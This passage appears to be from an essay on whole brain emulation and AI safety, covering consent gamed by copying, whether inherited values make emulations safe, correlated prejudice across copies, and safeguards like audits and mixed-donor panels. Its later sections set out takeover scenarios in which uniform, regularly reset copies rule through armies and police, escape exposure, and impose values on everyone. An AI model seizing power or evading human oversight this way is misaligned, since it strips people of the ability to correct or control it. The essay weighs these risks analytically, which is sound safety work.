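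But copying makes it easy to cheat. Suppose a copy of Maureen has only a 5 percent chance of agreeing, depending on its mood and how the employer puts the question. If the employer starts 100 copies and asks each in a slightly different way, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The employer could then delete the other 99 and truthfully report that Maureen's copy had consented. A fair rule would have to count every answer or let the employer ask only once.

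A copy that consents to a search by trial and deletion might picture itself as the one that survives, although nearly all of the copies made from it will be deleted. Some people regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of a day, and they might consent sincerely. But their consent wouldn't settle whether to delete a damaged copy that no longer saw it that way and begged the operator not to.

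The edited copy's approval would also be weak evidence, because the edit might have produced it. An employer could get a more independent opinion by starting an unedited Maureen from the saved state and letting her watch the edited copy work for a week. She might be pleased to see older staff on the software course, or alarmed at how slowly the edited copy noticed that someone needed help. If she asked the laboratory to undo the edit, the edited copy might well object, because by then it would have its own life.

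## Do inherited human values make emulations safe?

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope for emulations because a copied person would already care about others. They are mostly thinking about human extinction, not about job applicants, but they rely on the same inheritance that would carry over Maureen's view of older workers. Their argument goes:

1. An emulation starts with its donor's values.
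2. Human values include concern for other people.
3. A mind that starts with this concern is safer than one whose designers have to put it there.
4. So emulations are safer than minds designed from nothing.

The debate about this is theoretical, apart from some psychology on how living people behave when they have power.

### Copying especially good people

Bostrom listed inherited values as a possible advantage of emulation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, used this idea to argue for trying to develop emulations first. Designing a safe mind from scratch would require someone to specify fairness and happiness in terms a machine could use, and Eth thinks even a huge effort might fail. He argues that a properly made emulation would already have compassion.

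Eth also thinks people could survive a bad emulation. Like Hanson, Eth expects brains to tolerate small disturbances, and psychologists have some experience of recognising antisocial people. The world already had seven billion minds of human ability, and none had taken it over. Because brains are messy, an emulation would probably also be slow to improve its own intelligence, which would give people time to stop it.

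Bostrom objected that emulations would only add a danger. Designed AI could eventually become more powerful than any emulated brain, so humanity would have to get through two risky transitions instead of one. Eth replies that emulations could help with the second transition. If laboratories uploaded unusually intelligent and ethical people, those people could think faster than anyone alive and would be well suited to building designed AI safely. Eth would choose them from diverse cultures, hoping that together they would work out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

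Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, since more people would want to upload someone much better than themselves than someone much worse. Eth concedes that this may not last once companies run emulations for profit, because market forces would probably have a stronger effect on who gets copied.

Even before market pressures apply, there is a problem: the public can only choose people who seem ethical. Maureen has worked for a hospital for years, ranks universalism and benevolence first, and would have plenty of colleagues to vouch for her, who probably wouldn't mention the software course.

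### The argument's current defenders

A 2025 post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, defends a narrower version of the claim that inherited values make emulations safe. If someone scanned your brain and ran a faster copy, the copy would be more capable than you and would still want much of what you want. The post takes this as proof that a more intelligent mind can share a less intelligent one's goals. It claims that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it was copied from, but expects their values to diverge unless someone prevents it.

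But the post defends only aligning one mind with one person, and rejects aligning a mind with "human values" in general. Maureen's copy would then look after Maureen, and a 63-year-old applicant would benefit only if Maureen already cared about being fair to him.

In the comments, the original poster suggests choosing the first few batches of uploads for their philosophical competence, so that they don't make an early misconception permanent. A critic replies that this would over-represent atheists, and that people would object to being governed by a group so unlike them. Cryonics lists already over-represent atheists.

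*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) acknowledges that emulations might inherit aggression and power-seeking along with other human traits, but points out that they need only be safer than human-level minds built in other ways.

That comparison has changed since Eth wrote. Developers now train leading AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing instead of writing out a definition of fairness, and djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that these models already contain a detailed representation of human values. Developers can also see much more of what happens inside a model than inside a person, and will have put far more work into aligning and testing it. This doesn't show that designed minds are safe, because a model can represent human values without being guided by them, but emulations are no longer the only minds with a head start on safety.

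### Would the copy be as good as the donor?

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the objection that an emulation might be less moral than its donor because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Maureen has never had to decide whether to delete a colleague or accept a thousand copies of herself, so her conduct at the hospital is poor evidence of what she would do in either case.

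Copying errors might also matter more than Eth suggests. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and talk, which fits Eth's point about small disturbances. But djbinder observes that modest chemical changes, such as those from antidepressants or lack of sleep, can alter mood and memory. If the modellers got the brain's learning rules slightly wrong, the copy might resemble someone who had been on a drug for years, recognisably the same person but with a different temperament. In a worse case, the copy would be "effectively drunk or insane".

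### Caring about people is not the same as being on their side

In *3. Uploading* (2023), Roger Dearnaley argues that a mind with human values is not necessarily aligned with human beings. Stalin had human values, and people would not need locks or police if they naturally served one another's interests. Having human desires is different from wanting what is good for another person, which is unusual enough to have its own name, love. A truly aligned mind would have no selfish desires, and Dearnaley thinks even devoted parents are not that selfless.

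Uploads wouldn't be aligned with one another either. An upload that raised its IQ to 1,000 would still be helpless against an uploaded Stalin with an IQ of 10,000. A virtual palace wouldn't keep a dictator happy, because dictators also want admiration, security and control over how other people live. Dearnaley concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and that people would need to build aligned AI first to police the uploads.

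This argument is convincing against the claim that emulations would be safe just because they were human, but less so against the claim that they would be safer than designed minds. Dearnaley grants that most people have some sort of conscience and are generally not quite as badly aligned as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If a designed mind might turn out like that machine, even a small advantage would count in favour of emulations.

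Prejudice is a different problem. Most people care about others, but not about everyone equally. Suppose Maureen's copy gives a benefit to an older worker 0.9 times the weight of the same benefit to a younger one. How much harm this does depends on what the copy is distributing.

If it is dividing a training budget between two groups of equal size, and each extra pound does less good than the last, the harm may be small. With benefits that grow as the logarithm of spending, the best split by the copy's own lights gives older workers:

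0.9 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 47 percent

An emulation that sincerely cares about everyone could still exclude a group almost completely if nobody had the power to overrule it. For example, it might allocate places on a training course and slightly prefer younger workers. If all the candidates would benefit equally, it would choose a younger candidate for each place, and older workers would get none until the younger candidates ran out.

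### Does power change people or reveal them?

Dearnaley quotes the old line that power corrupts. Psychologists have tested it on living people, mostly students playing for small stakes.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had people lead groups in a game and decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total payout. Among 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more options. In a second experiment with 240 people, the more honest leaders behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

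Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) found evidence that power reveals what people are already like. When they gave students cues of power, such as a seat in a professor's chair, those who usually attended to other people's needs became more responsible, while those who tended to keep track of favours became more selfish.

Some research on subtle cues has failed to replicate. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled having power were worse at taking another person's point of view. Ten years later, the Many Labs 3 project repeated one of their experiments with about 3,000 participants and found almost no effect. Results from games with real money and real control over others deserve more weight.

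Itesh Sachdev and Richard Bourhis (1985) found a link between power and prejudice. They sorted students into arbitrary groups, much as Tajfel had, but varied how much control each group had over the rewards. Groups favoured themselves when they had power, but hardly did so when they had none.

Power probably lets people act on what they already want and also makes some fairly honest people worse. Maureen's career fits the first effect well, since she is fair with a scoring sheet and unfair without one. Giving her copy more discretion would make its decisions more like her decisions about the software course, even if power didn't corrupt it.

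### A thousand officials or one official a thousand times

Using the figures assumed earlier, older staff lost 48 places on the course because of Maureen's habit, and they would lose 48 million if a million copies had the same habit.

Copies are distinctive because they tend to make the same mistakes. Their number alone doesn't set them apart, since a million different people with the same harmful habit would do just as much harm.

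Suppose a government needs 1,000 officials, each of whom will decide 100 benefit claims a year from people over sixty. One candidate in ten is biased and would wrongly refuse 20 of the 100. The others would refuse nobody unfairly. The government could hire 1,000 people at random, scan one person at random and make 1,000 copies, or scan ten people and make 100 copies of each. If the donors' biases are independent, then:

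standard deviation of unfair refusals = 6,000 / √(effective number of donors)

The 6,000 comes from the case with one donor, where the total is either 20,000 or zero.

| Who does the job | Expected unfair refusals a year | Standard deviation | Chance that every official is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different people | 2,000 | 190 | Practically zero |
| Ten donors, 100 copies each | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1 in 10 billion |
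| One donor, 1,000 copies | 2,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 10 |

The expected number of unfair refusals is the same in every row. With 1,000 different people, the total will almost certainly be near 2,000. With one donor, there is a 90 percent chance of no unfair refusals and a 10 percent chance of 20,000.

The copies' errors would also fall on the same claimants. Suppose a woman of 66 can apply to five different offices. If the officials judge independently and each has a 2 percent chance (0.1 × 0.2) of wrongly refusing her, the chance that all five do is about 3 in a billion. But if copies in the same state read the same form, they may all give the same answer. Her chance of being refused by all five would then be 2 percent, and an appeal to another copy would be useless.

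Using a single donor might still be better for some purposes. A hundred biased officials among a thousand are hard to find because each makes only 20 bad decisions a year, but any decent audit would reveal 20,000 bad decisions with the same cause. The government could then correct all the copies at once. A shared bias is therefore most dangerous when nobody audits the decisions or when the copies do the auditing themselves.

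### What if the copies took over?

Shulman describes a scenario of Bostrom's in which a single emulation makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to find further improvements, and eventually imposes objectionable values on everyone. Shulman adds that the emulation might not need to become much more intelligent, because it could rule through the regularly reset army and police described earlier.

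A human dictator depends on thousands of people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Suppose each of 1,000 officials has a 1 percent chance of exposing some illegal plan. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 percent

If the officials are copies that all react in the same way, the chance is 1 percent. For real copies, the chance would be between the two figures because their experiences would differ, but resetting them would remove many of those differences.

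Copies might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for people who care about their own survival, but to copies who think of deletion as routine, the losses would matter only until someone built new hardware.

Shulman sees both risks and benefits in uniform copies. They would make it easier for a single power to take control of the world, which would be terrible if it had bad values. But a single power could also stop the kind of unrestrained competition that might strip emulations of everything humans care about. Shulman therefore wants people to carefully select, test and cultivate the first emulations.

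A takeover by copies of Maureen would probably be mild. They might abolish hunger and still put everyone over sixty on a separate, simpler computer system, sincerely believing this was kind. The people affected would have no officials to complain to except copies of Maureen.

### Partly human minds

Research on emulation might also lead to AI that is less human than an emulation. Neuroscientists could discover how the brain learns before they can copy a whole person, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build systems that only partly resemble a brain.

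Eth expects AI that only partly resembles a human brain to be the most dangerous kind. The more brain-like an AI is, the messier it is, and the harder it is to give it the values its designers choose. Only a very close copy makes up for this, because it already has human values. Eth therefore draws safety as a J-shaped curve, which falls as AI becomes more like a brain and then rises steeply near full emulation. Research aimed at full emulation could stall at the least safe stage before reaching it.

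The 2026 post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* accepts that a true emulation would be mostly aligned with humanity and probably worth the risk. Its whole argument rests on the danger of falling short of one. A project would first have to solve many smaller problems, and solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of them would help AI developers without producing a person. Using machine learning to fill gaps in a scan would make things worse, because it is easier to train a part that works than one that works as it does in a human. The result might act like its donor for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else.

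SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than today's language models. It quotes one of the company's neuroscientists, who hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

Steven Byrnes, a researcher, agrees in the comments on the post that most emulation projects would probably do harm, but he favours mapping whole brains. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, while innate drives such as compassion depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere. Scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take three centuries, and a map could show which to study first. If he is right, researchers could learn where human kindness comes from without revealing much more about how people learn.

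Everitt and colleagues also report that Jilk and colleagues defend brain-like AI, arguing that our long experience of human drives would help us anticipate its dangers. That seems doubtful for a system with only some of those drives.

The same split could affect prejudice. A system with human-like learning might pick up a stereotype from what it saw, but lack the wish to be fair that would make it stop and check. In the model of the implicit association test used earlier, Maureen usually overcame her association, so she made only 3.8 extra mistakes per 100 answers. A system with the same association that could never overcome it would make 20.

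### Could ordinary safeguards cope?

Defenders of emulation can reply that people have dealt with human faults for thousands of years. 80,000 Hours suggests that our experience of human minds could make emulations easier to understand than other AI. It also expects scientists to emulate simple animals well before people, which would give governments some warning. Existing courts, elections and audits were designed to deal with selfish and prejudiced people.

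They were also designed for people who all live at about the same speed. If an emulation ran a thousand times faster than a human, a six-month trial would last 500 subjective years, and the emulation could do a lot of damage before the verdict. But djbinder estimates that on current hardware, early emulations could run at most about five times faster than people. The same trial would then last two and a half subjective years, which a court could handle.

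The high cost of running early emulations would also make them safer. By djbinder's central estimate, each one would need the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour to run, so the thousand officials in the example would cost $40 million an hour. A million copies would need 20 billion chips, about 200 times the number forecast in djbinder's sources for the end of 2027. Mass copying would have to wait until emulations were much cheaper, which would give people a chance to find a donor's faults in the first few copies before those faults spread.

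Dearnaley proposes that all the copies of one person share that person's single vote in elections, so a million copies of Maureen would have no more say than one neighbour. The rule would stop a clan of copies from winning power by copying itself, but it wouldn't stop employers from giving that clan every recruitment job in the country.

Mixing clans would deal more directly with the biases that copies of one donor share. Shulman's joint inspection teams would include a member of every ruling clan, and each member would have its own way of alerting the outside world. Suppose a hospital similarly put emulations of three different donors on each recruitment panel. If one donor in ten is biased and the biases are independent, the chance that all three members are biased is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for three copies of the same donor.

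But Shulman designed these teams to catch treaty violations, which every member would recognise and want to report. A recruiter can't report a prejudice it hasn't noticed. If all three donors grew up hearing that older people are hopeless with computers, the panel could reject a capable 63-year-old without any member objecting.
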